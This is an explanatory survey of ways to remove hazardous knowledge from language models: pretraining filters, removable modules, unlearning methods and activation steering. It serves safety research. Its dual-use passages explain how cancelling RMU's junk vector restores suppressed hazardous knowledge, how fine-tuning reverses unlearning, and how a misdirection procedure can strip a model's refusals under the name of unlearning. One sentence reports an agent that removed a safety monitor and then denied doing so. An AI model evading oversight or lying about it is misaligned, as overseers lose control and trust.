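| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Roland and colleagues also asked the models to continue a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring noise outside. The GRAM model wrote about a small glowing alien when its module for alien encounters was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields without it. In a test with up to 20 modules, the model still kept the topics separate, though removal became somewhat less thorough with more modules.

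The next models had 800 million weights and trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The forget domains, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the retained data so that unfamiliarity with the format of papers would not be mistaken for a lack of virology knowledge.

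GRAM was tested in five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. It came close to matching five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute. The finished model also worked with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way, and it did as well on virology as with the virology module alone. This result is the basis for counting 16 configurations from one training run. The developer can also turn a module partly on, which restores part of the capability without changing general performance.

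Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general English, which they can also learn from other text, whereas large models also learn virology itself. The results for the 2-billion and 5-billion models are less certain. Roland and colleagues trained each only once, and a change in how they combined batches made the largest GRAM model better at retained virology than they had intended.

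### When half the labels are missing

Filtering is hard to beat when the labels are right, so Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. The filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM trained on it with all modules on and all weights trainable.

With all its modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forget domains, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99. Absorption would explain the result, though Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules much smaller before GRAM worked well in this setting.

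Even allowing for ordinary language skill, a ratio of 0.60 is a long way from the 100-fold slowdown on Wikipedia biology.

The size of masking's advantage also depends on how many hazardous documents real filters miss. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist missed only 2 percent on its labelled test set, so a filter that misses half is a very weak baseline. The bilingual test is more informative because masking removed more than filtering did even when 1 percent of the labels were missing.

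### The comparison with LoRA adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, may be a simpler way to get most of these benefits. The developer first trains a model on filtered data and freezes it, then trains a small adapter on each forget domain. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$, and only they learn. Leaving out $BA$ gives back the filtered model.

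Roland and colleagues gave each LoRA adapter as many weights as a GRAM module. In tests on dual-use subjects, the two methods were about equally good at keeping and removing capabilities, and LoRA's results also stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion weights. In another experiment, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and found little difference. So when the methods do differ, the cause is probably how the modules learn rather than how they are built.

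LoRA and GRAM differed in two ways. Switching on several LoRA adapters at once made performance worse in every subject, while GRAM's modules could be combined without this problem. With half the labels missing, LoRA scored 0.85, no better than filtering, because its frozen base model had learned from the unlabelled text.

Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less well if they are trained on it only after pretraining, which would put adapters at a disadvantage. Training on the subject late made little difference in these tests, but Roland and colleagues warn that their tests favour LoRA because they used small forget domains and a single pass through the data. For a developer with good labels and customers who each need one restricted subject, the results give little reason to prefer GRAM.

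### What these tests leave open

Nearly all the evidence is loss measured on text. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small for WMDP scores to mean much, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether their models could carry out dangerous tasks. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training changes the weights again and could strengthen or weaken the boundary between core and modules.

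Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take considerable engineering work and add complexity that developers may want to avoid. Amodei described this research as a promising route to safer open models, but it has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be."

### Choosing what to remove before training

GRAM also requires the developer to choose the domains before training begins. If a danger emerges a year later in a domain that wasn't chosen, such as materials science, the developer will have no module to delete.

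Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, reduce this problem by making the removable units very small. Their method, NULLs, was developed at the same time as GRAM. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Every layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active when the model trains on it.

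NULLs does not block any gradients, so the shared neurons can learn a fact that appears in only one article. However, updates from millions of other articles interfere with that learning. These updates interfere much less with the article's own sinks, so the sinks learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons.

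Ghosal and colleagues tested the model by switching off an article's sinks and using those of the most similar article instead. The model mostly lost the facts found only in the first article but kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second test, they grouped web text into 5,000 topics and treated the Harry Potter books as one more source. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the books' text no better than a model that had never been trained on them.

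This suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but is less suitable for a biosecurity team because many papers may describe the same dangerous technique. If each paper is its own source, the model will tend to store the technique in the shared neurons, and deleting sinks won't remove it. Grouping the papers by topic would avoid this, but someone would again have to choose the topics in advance. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

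*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned into removable parts. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method adds new experts for the hazardous subject and trains the model to use them for that subject. After these experts were deleted, the remaining weights still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of performance on the WMDP biology test, so a separate cleanup step had to remove the leftover knowledge. The routing rule can keep new biology knowledge out of the original experts, but it doesn't remove what they already contain.

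## Unlearning after training

Filtering and localised removal both require a developer to choose the forget domain before pretraining. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer can use it against a hazard discovered after training. It also takes far less compute. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to a model with 7 billion weights in eight updates on a single chip, using about 10 million tokens of forget-domain text. Pretraining a *Deep Ignorance* model of about the same size took 128 chips five days.

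Unlearning also needs only examples of what to forget. Unlearning with only half the virology papers may still affect what the model learned from the rest, because the papers have so much in common. Li and colleagues relied on this when they used research papers and code for unlearning, without the WMDP questions, and scores on those questions still fell.

Most methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts:

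$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget part makes the model worse on forget-domain text and the retain part keeps it the same on other text, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget part.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on the forget set $F$. This is the same as minimising

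$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$. The idea is to run training backwards on the unwanted text.

In practice, gradient ascent soon wrecks the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traces the damage to the size of the updates. When a model trains on a token with probability $p$, the update to that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. Ordinary training raises $p$ towards 1, so the updates shrink as the model learns, but gradient ascent lowers $p$ towards 0, so they grow to full size and stay there. The loss, $-\log p$, also grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages everything else that depends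 on them.

In one test by Zhang and colleagues, forgetting was most effective at the sixth update and then got rapidly worse, and the models ended up writing gibberish. The researchers call this failure catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop early, but the right moment to do so varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

Describing gradient ascent as running training backwards is also misleading. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, that it moves the weights along a new path rather than retracing the original one, and that this leaves the model's underlying representations largely intact.

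### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues fix the runaway updates with a different forget loss. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

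Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example hardly affects the weights. In a simple model that Zhang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the weights drift away in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimisation.

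Researchers tested negative preference optimisation on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of the authors. Fine-tuning a second model without those authors takes little compute, so researchers can use a statistical test to look for differences between the two models. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, negative preference optimisation with a retain loss was the only method that passed this test while largely keeping the model's other abilities. The treated model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about those authors also began to give that answer to common-sense questions.

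Later methods do better on TOFU, but unlearning its invented authors is easier than unlearning dangerous knowledge. A model learns about these authors only during a brief fine-tuning run, whereas it learns virology throughout pretraining and connects it with the rest of biology.

### RMU

Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on the model's activations rather than its predictions. Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the activations that text $x$ produces at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $a_0(x)$ those it produces in a frozen copy of the original. The losses are

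$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\big\| a_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\big\| a_\theta(x) - a_0(x) \big\|^2$$

where $R$ is the retain text, $u$ is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ is a large constant. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change, which keeps the method cheap enough for large models.

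Suppose the forget sentence is "Influenza viruses mutate quickly" and the retain sentence is "The Danube flows through Vienna". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the chosen layer has two activations instead of several thousand.

1. In the original model, the forget sentence produces the activations (1, 2) and the retain sentence (2, 1).
2. The software draws the random direction (0.6, −0.8). With $c = 10$, the target for forget text is (6, −8).
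3. The forget loss starts at $(1-6)^2 + (2+8)^2 = 125$. The retain loss starts at zero, because nothing has changed yet.
4. An update moves the forget sentence's activations to (2, 0), and the forget loss falls to 80. The same update shifts the retain sentence's activations slightly, to (2.1, 0.8), for a retain loss of 0.05.
5. With $\alpha = 100$, the small shift now adds 5 to the total loss, so later updates pull the retain sentence back towards (2, 1) while they push the forget sentence on towards (6, −8).

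After training, the later layers still receive their usual activations for the sentence about the Danube, but for the sentence about influenza they receive a large vector unrelated to its meaning, and the model produces nonsense.

Li and colleagues reported these scores before and after RMU (chance on the biology and cybersecurity questions is about 25 percent):

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
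|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. LLMU, which relies partly on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's biology score by only four points but cut its MMLU score to 44.7 and its conversation score to 1.

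The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but losses were larger in subjects close to the forget domain. Scores on college biology and computer science held up, while those on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as retain text, so the training did not show the model which virology knowledge to keep. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because papers so close to the forget domain helped the model relearn it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

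### What RMU does inside the model

Because RMU changes only three layers, Li and colleagues suspected that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. A few months later, Andy Arditi found this to be largely true in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), a short research note that compares the treated Zephyr model's activations with the original's on hazardous prompts. The activations match in the early layers and diverge abruptly at the layer RMU targets, where the treated model's also become much larger. In effect, RMU trains the model to recognise hazardous text and add a large "junk" vector to its own activations.

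When Arditi cancelled the junk vector, the model wrote coherently about hazardous subjects again. It also recovered about 71 percent of the lost score in biology and 45 percent in cybersecurity, so that much of the effect was suppression. The rest of the loss may involve more than suppression, perhaps because RMU makes neurons that once carried hazardous knowledge write junk instead, but early experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

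Barez and colleagues cite a related weakness. If the activations for some hazardous text are already larger than the random vector, the push towards that vector may be too weak to disrupt them. Other researchers have proposed scaling the vector to the text.

### Misdirection can change other behaviours

If RMU works by adding a vector, the choice of vector should matter. In *Beyond forgetting* (January 2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random vector with directions that carry a meaning, such as truthfulness. They found the truthfulness direction by training a simple classifier to separate the activations of true and false answers, and used the classifier's weights as the vector $v$. They then trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text from $a_0(x)$ to $a_0(x) + c\,v$. In a second procedure, they trained the model to remove the component of its activations along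 $v$.

Both procedures lowered scores on hazardous questions, and both changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The figures are percentages:

| Change to activations on hazardous text | Behaviour measured | Original model | Random vector | Meaningful vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add truthfulness | Zephyr picks the true answer | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Add positive sentiment | Zephyr calls negative reviews positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
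| Add country-to-capital instruction | Zephyr names the capital unprompted | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Add refusal | Llama 3 8B refuses harmless requests | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Remove refusal | Llama 3 8B refuses harmful requests | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |

The training applied these vectors only to text about biology and cybersecurity, but the new behaviours appeared in answers to everyday requests and film reviews. The retain loss was supposed to prevent this spread beyond the forget domain. A developer who tests an unlearned model only for hazardous knowledge and general knowledge could miss it. The Llama model that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.8 for the original.

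A random vector is safer, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to any particular concept. Even so, one version of Mistral 7B treated with a random vector gave no usable answer for 93 percent of the positive reviews it had to classify, while the original model answered all of them. The vector also has to stay fixed. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every update, the pushes cancelled out and Zephyr's score on hazardous questions fell by only 1.3 points, compared with 27.9 for a fixed vector.

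Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures may only mask knowledge. They also warn that someone could use the procedures to weaken a model's safeguards and call it unlearning. The model that lost its refusals shows that this is a real possibility, although its MMLU score also fell by almost nine points, which might reveal the tampering.

### Second-order methods

RMU and gradient ascent estimate their effect on retained abilities from a small batch of text at each step. McKinney and colleagues instead measure in advance how sensitive the model's outputs on retain text are to every weight, and choose the update accordingly. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the change in those outputs is approximately

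$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records the sensitivities. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss, the update that raises this loss most for a given disturbance to the retain text is proportional to

$$\delta \propto G^{-1} g$$

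Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising either by 1 raises the forget loss by 1, but the retain text is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. Gradient ascent raises both weights equally, by 1 each, which raises the forget loss by 2 and disturbs the retain text by $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 1) = 50.5$. The Gauss-Newton update gets the same increase in forget loss by raising the first weight by 0.02 and the second by 1.98, with a disturbance of about 2.

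For a model with 7 billion weights, $G$ would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, far too many to store. McKinney and colleagues use an established approximation, K-FAC, which replaces the part of $G$ for each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices. They call the combined method K-FADE. It needs no separate retain loss because $G$ already limits the damage to the model's performance on the retain text.

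They compared it on Zephyr with RMU and with ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless, coherent answers on hazardous subjects. The last column gives the average KL per token, in hundredths, on 30,000 everyday instructions:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation | Change on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.20 | 0 |
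| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 2.9 |

RMU, K-FADE and ELM all reduce accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to close to chance and lower MMLU scores by one or two points. They differ more in how much they disturb the rest of the model's behavior, with K-FADE causing little more than half as much disturbance as RMU. RMU and K-FADE made the model produce gibberish on a narrow set of topics. For RMU these included almost any mention of viruses or hacking, while for K-FADE they were mostly cell biology, virology and genetics. ELM rarely caused gibberish but made the model noticeably worse at programming, and the model responded to simple C programs with irrelevant remarks.

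On the TOFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors, a single K-FADE update produced a model that the statistical test could not distinguish from one retrained without those authors. A recent variant of negative preference optimisation failed the test. However, K-FADE's answers about forgotten authors were sometimes just strings of repeated names, which a retrained model would not write.

McKinney and colleagues themselves consider a chance-level WMDP score a poor measure of unlearning. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues found no method that matches a model retrained without the forget set. The standard test models, such as Zephyr from 2023, are also small and dated, so results on them are weak evidence about today's leading models. McKinney and colleagues expect K-FADE to scale to larger models because its memory use grows roughly in proportion to model size and other researchers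 have applied the underlying approximation to a model with 52 billion weights.

### Applying the update again

Fine-tuning quickly reversed all three methods in McKinney and colleagues' tests, so they can't be relied on to protect open-weight models. But if a company keeps its weights private and a customer's fine-tuning brings hazardous knowledge back, the company can unlearn it again before letting the customer use the model. One of RMU's developers made this point in response to Arditi's note and said they had designed the method for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service.

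With K-FADE, the company doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure. It can store the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it to each fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \big(\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Reapplying the unlearning update takes one addition per weight. McKinney and colleagues tried it on models they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers and the forget set. It lowered the biology score again in every case but restored only part of the original effect. K-FADE's update worked considerably better than RMU's or ELM's. A company would still need to test each model before release and check that the update hasn't damaged the skill the customer was paying for.

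### Problems specific to safety

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning is much better suited to privacy than to safety, because a dangerous capability may draw on many pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own. A model that has unlearned a software exploit might reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts, and one that has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis might produce another route to the same substance. Developers may therefore have to keep revising the forget set as they discover new forms of the capability.

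Another problem is that a model may need dangerous knowledge to behave safely. A coding assistant without knowledge of how attackers exploit a certain flaw may fail to notice it in a customer's program, or may write it into new code. A model without knowledge of pathogens may not recognise that a request is dangerous. Barez and colleagues offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result, but RMU's damage to models' knowledge of introductory computer security makes it plausible. A developer could reduce the problem by screening requests with a separate model that keeps the knowledge, though this would not help the coding assistant write safer programs.

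They also expect unlearning to interfere with other safety measures, and one of Dang and colleagues' procedures did this, removing refusals along with hazardous knowledge. Each round of unlearning starts from a model that previous rounds have degraded, so a developer who responds to new hazards one at a time may gradually lose much of the model's usefulness.

Methods that leave the weights unchanged can avoid this cumulative damage. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) freeze the model and train small add-on networks that reduce selected activations when the input concerns the forget domain. This took 14 gibibytes of memory, compared with 71 for methods that update the whole model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged and reduces Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent,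 while its MMLU score falls by less than one point. Prenkaj and colleagues' tests show that knowledge of the forget domain is hard to extract through prompts, but the frozen weights still contain it, despite their claim that "the knowledge is gone, not merely harder to reach".

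## Leaving the knowledge in and steering behaviour

Developers who favour steering see the knowledge left in the weights as an advantage. A model that retains knowledge of virology can help a virologist, and most people who ask about viruses mean no harm. These developers would rather shape how the model uses its knowledge, including whom it helps, what it refuses and whether it is honest.

### The case for shaping behaviour

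Most dangerous knowledge is dual-use. Facts about how a virus enters a cell can help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more infectious. A model with good judgement could share these facts with the vaccine designer and withhold them from the other user, although it usually has only the user's own words to judge by.

Deleting undesirable material from the training data might make a model harder to control. Siddiqui and colleagues, who support limits on capability, cite an argument that a model trained without such examples represents their content less well internally, which makes later training less effective. For instance, a model that has never read a fraudulent email may be worse at recognising one.

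Many faults don't depend on specific knowledge. A chatbot needs no special facts to flatter its users, and a model that understands fraud or fiction has to understand deceit. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Deleting every virology paper from the training data would not make such behaviour less likely.

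Steering may also help with hazards that nobody foresaw. Filtering and localised removal both require a list of forbidden subjects, and that list will be incomplete. A model that understands why some help is harmful might decline a dangerous request on a subject missing from the list. OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it writes that models must understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

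*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI writes that a model that only follows instructions literally fails where people need it most, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The passage also describes the opposite danger, that a model decides privately what someone "really" wants and acts on its own guess. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise overlooked consequences with the user and leave the decision to them.

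Anthropic has moved in the same direction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. An earlier version relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judging the situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new version as an attempt to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI still relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

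OpenAI also values access to information for its own sake. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls wide access to AI the best path forward and lists health, science and education among the areas that should benefit. OpenAI had earlier written that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Removing a whole subject from a model fits poorly with these aims because it withholds the knowledge from students as well as criminals.

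The last argument for steering is that it is easier to adjust than data filtering. A developer who filters out the wrong text has to pretrain again, but one who steers too hard can reduce the strength or turn the steering off. Different products can also use different settings.

These arguments are strongest for tendencies and for knowledge with many good uses. They are weaker for detailed weapon instructions, which few honest users need. Siddiqui and colleagues' objection that attackers can exploit any judgement based on context also still applies. The companies don't rely on judgement alone. Constantin reports that most rules in OpenAI's Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, but firm limits remain where people need protection. Anthropic has written a constitution, but it has also tested pretraining filters and worked on removable modules.

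### How activation steering works

The case for leaving the knowledge in depends on how reliably developers can steer the model's behaviour, either by changing its activations while it runs or by training it further.

In a transformer, each token's activations pass from layer to layer through the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to them. Activation steering adds another vector to change the model's behaviour. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If flattery corresponds to a direction, adding that direction to the activations should make the answer more flattering, and subtracting it should make the answer more candid.

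The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write two groups of prompts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. For example, use the same questions twice, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to be candid.
2. Run the model on both groups and record its activations at a chosen layer $\ell$.
3. Average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector $v$.
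4. When the model answers new prompts, add a multiple of $v$ to its activations at that layer.

If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and each group has $n$ prompts, then

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{-}) \qquad\qquad h_\ell'(x) = h_\ell(x) + \alpha v$$

The prompts $x_i^+$ show the behaviour and the prompts $x_i^-$ don't. Subtracting the averages cancels what the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

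Suppose the layer has only two activations. The flattering prompts produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 2). The candid prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 5), with an average of (2, 4). The steering vector is therefore

$$v = (5, 2) - (2, 4) = (3, -2)$$

A user now asks for an opinion on a poem, and the model's activations are (4, 3). With $\alpha = -0.5$, steering changes them to

$$(4, 3) - 0.5\,(3, -2) = (2.5, 4)$$

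This is close to the candid average of (2, 4), so the later layers should produce a more candid answer. With $\alpha = -2$ the result would be (−2, 7), which is far from both groups. The later layers have never processed activations like these and may produce nonsense. The developer therefore has to find a strength that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text, and a layer where the change has the intended effect. For behaviours such as refusal, researchers usually choose layers near the middle of the network.

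### How reliably one vector works

A steering vector is computed from averages, so it may work much better on some prompts than others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour changed as they increased the vector's strength. The effect varied widely between questions, and on some the vector reduced that preference. Some vectors also encoded superficial features of the examples, such as which letter labelled the answer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact rates say little about current models, but an average effect can still hide failures in individual cases.

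*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler alternatives on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best overall, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with difference-of-means vectors was far behind. However, difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in a text.

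This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use vectors as a general means of control, since prompting takes even less work. It matters less for safety, because *AxBench* did not test steering against users who wanted the opposite behaviour. A clever user may get the model to ignore a developer's instruction, but a vector acts on the activations whatever the user writes.

Vectors may be better suited to character traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure for traits including malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. A language model writes the contrasting instructions and test questions from a description of the trait, and software then calculates the difference of means. Subtracting the vector while a model answered questions weakened the trait, but strong steering also reduced the model's general ability.

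The same researchers found a less damaging option for a developer fine-tuning a model on data that might teach it a bad trait. The developer adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Because the vector already moves the model towards the trait, training doesn't need to change the weights as much in that direction. The researchers could also predict how a dataset would change the model by measuring how far the dataset's examples lay along the vector. They tested two open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

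### Steering only when the subject comes up

All these methods steer every prompt. That makes sense for flattery, which can appear in any conversation, but a developer who wants to suppress virology has no reason to alter answers about cooking. In May 2026, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* introduced GUARD-IT, a method that steers only when a prompt concerns the subject to be forgotten. Its developers identify three problems with using an ordinary steering vector for unlearning: a single vector for a broad subject averages directions that may conflict, it disturbs unrelated answers, and adding it changes the size of the activations, which can destabilise later layers.

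GUARD-IT prepares its vectors in advance. A small separate model with 22 million weights turns each forget-domain document into a list of numbers that reflects its topic, and the software groups similar documents into clusters. It then runs the main model on each cluster and averages the activations at one layer. A virology collection might produce separate clusters for influenza and for laboratory methods. The software also calculates the average activations $r$ for retain-domain text.

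When a user sends a prompt, the small model compares it with every cluster. If no similarity reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 in the tests on Llama models, the main model runs normally. Otherwise, the software averages the activations of the matching clusters to get $p$, and removes the part of $p$ that points in the same direction as retain-domain text:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

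It rescales $v$ to the typical size of the model's activations, giving $\hat v$, then subtracts a multiple of it and restores the activations to their original length:

$$h' = \big(h - \alpha \hat v\big)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}$$

Suppose $r$ is (5, 0), $p$ is (3, 4) and activations typically have length 5. The part of $p$ that points along $r$ is (3, 0), so $v$ is (0, 4), and rescaling gives $\hat v = (0, 5)$. A prompt about influenza produces the activations (3, 4), which also have length 5. With $\alpha = 0.2$, subtracting $\alpha \hat v$ gives (3, 3), whose length is about 4.24, and restoring the original length gives roughly (3.54, 3.54). This turns the activations about 8 degrees away from the forget domain. A question about cooking would not open the gate, so its activations would not change.

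In GUARD-IT, the best layer to steer was in the first quarter of the network, earlier than is usual for steering behaviour. GUARD-IT suggests that models process associations with particular people and things earlier than abstract traits. Preparation took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on a single chip.

### What gated steering achieved

The main tests used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights had to forget either 1 or 5 percent of the authors. The tests compared GUARD-IT with 12 methods that change the weights and 4 that don't. In all six combinations of model and task, the model with GUARD-IT still wrote fluently, and its usefulness on other material stayed within 0.01 of the original model's score (on a scale from 0 to 1). Its forgetting score was at least 0.53, where higher is better. None of the 16 other methods did as well on all three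 measures in every combination, though several had better overall scores in particular cases, especially on the largest model.

The gate accounts for much of this. When the researchers applied a single vector to every prompt instead, the smallest model's usefulness fell to zero.

They also tested whether the gate alone would have been enough by keeping it and replacing the steering with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score on the easier task was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for steering, because the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which the instruction hardly changed. Steering therefore lowers that probability as well as stopping the model from volunteering the answer.

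When models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters had to forget 1 percent of the authors, a statistical test detected no difference between GUARD-IT's answers and those of a model that was never trained on those authors. The test did detect a difference on the harder task.

One experiment showed that a steered model can differ detectably from a model that never learned the material. Researchers tested five techniques for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Without steering, all five separated the texts the model was meant to forget from unseen texts almost perfectly, scoring about 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With steering, four of them scored about 0.25. They were consistently wrong because steering made the model rate the texts it was meant to forget as less likely than unseen ones. Someone who knows about the steering can therefore reverse these techniques'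 guesses and score about 0.75.

GUARD-IT lowered the Zephyr model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions slightly more than RMU did, and preserved slightly more of its general knowledge. To test repeated requests, the researchers split the authors to be forgotten into ten groups and removed them one after another from two models. GUARD-IT's results barely changed, but the methods that train the weights had fallen to an overall score of zero in 8 of 16 cases by the end. A developer can also inspect, adjust or withdraw each stored vector.

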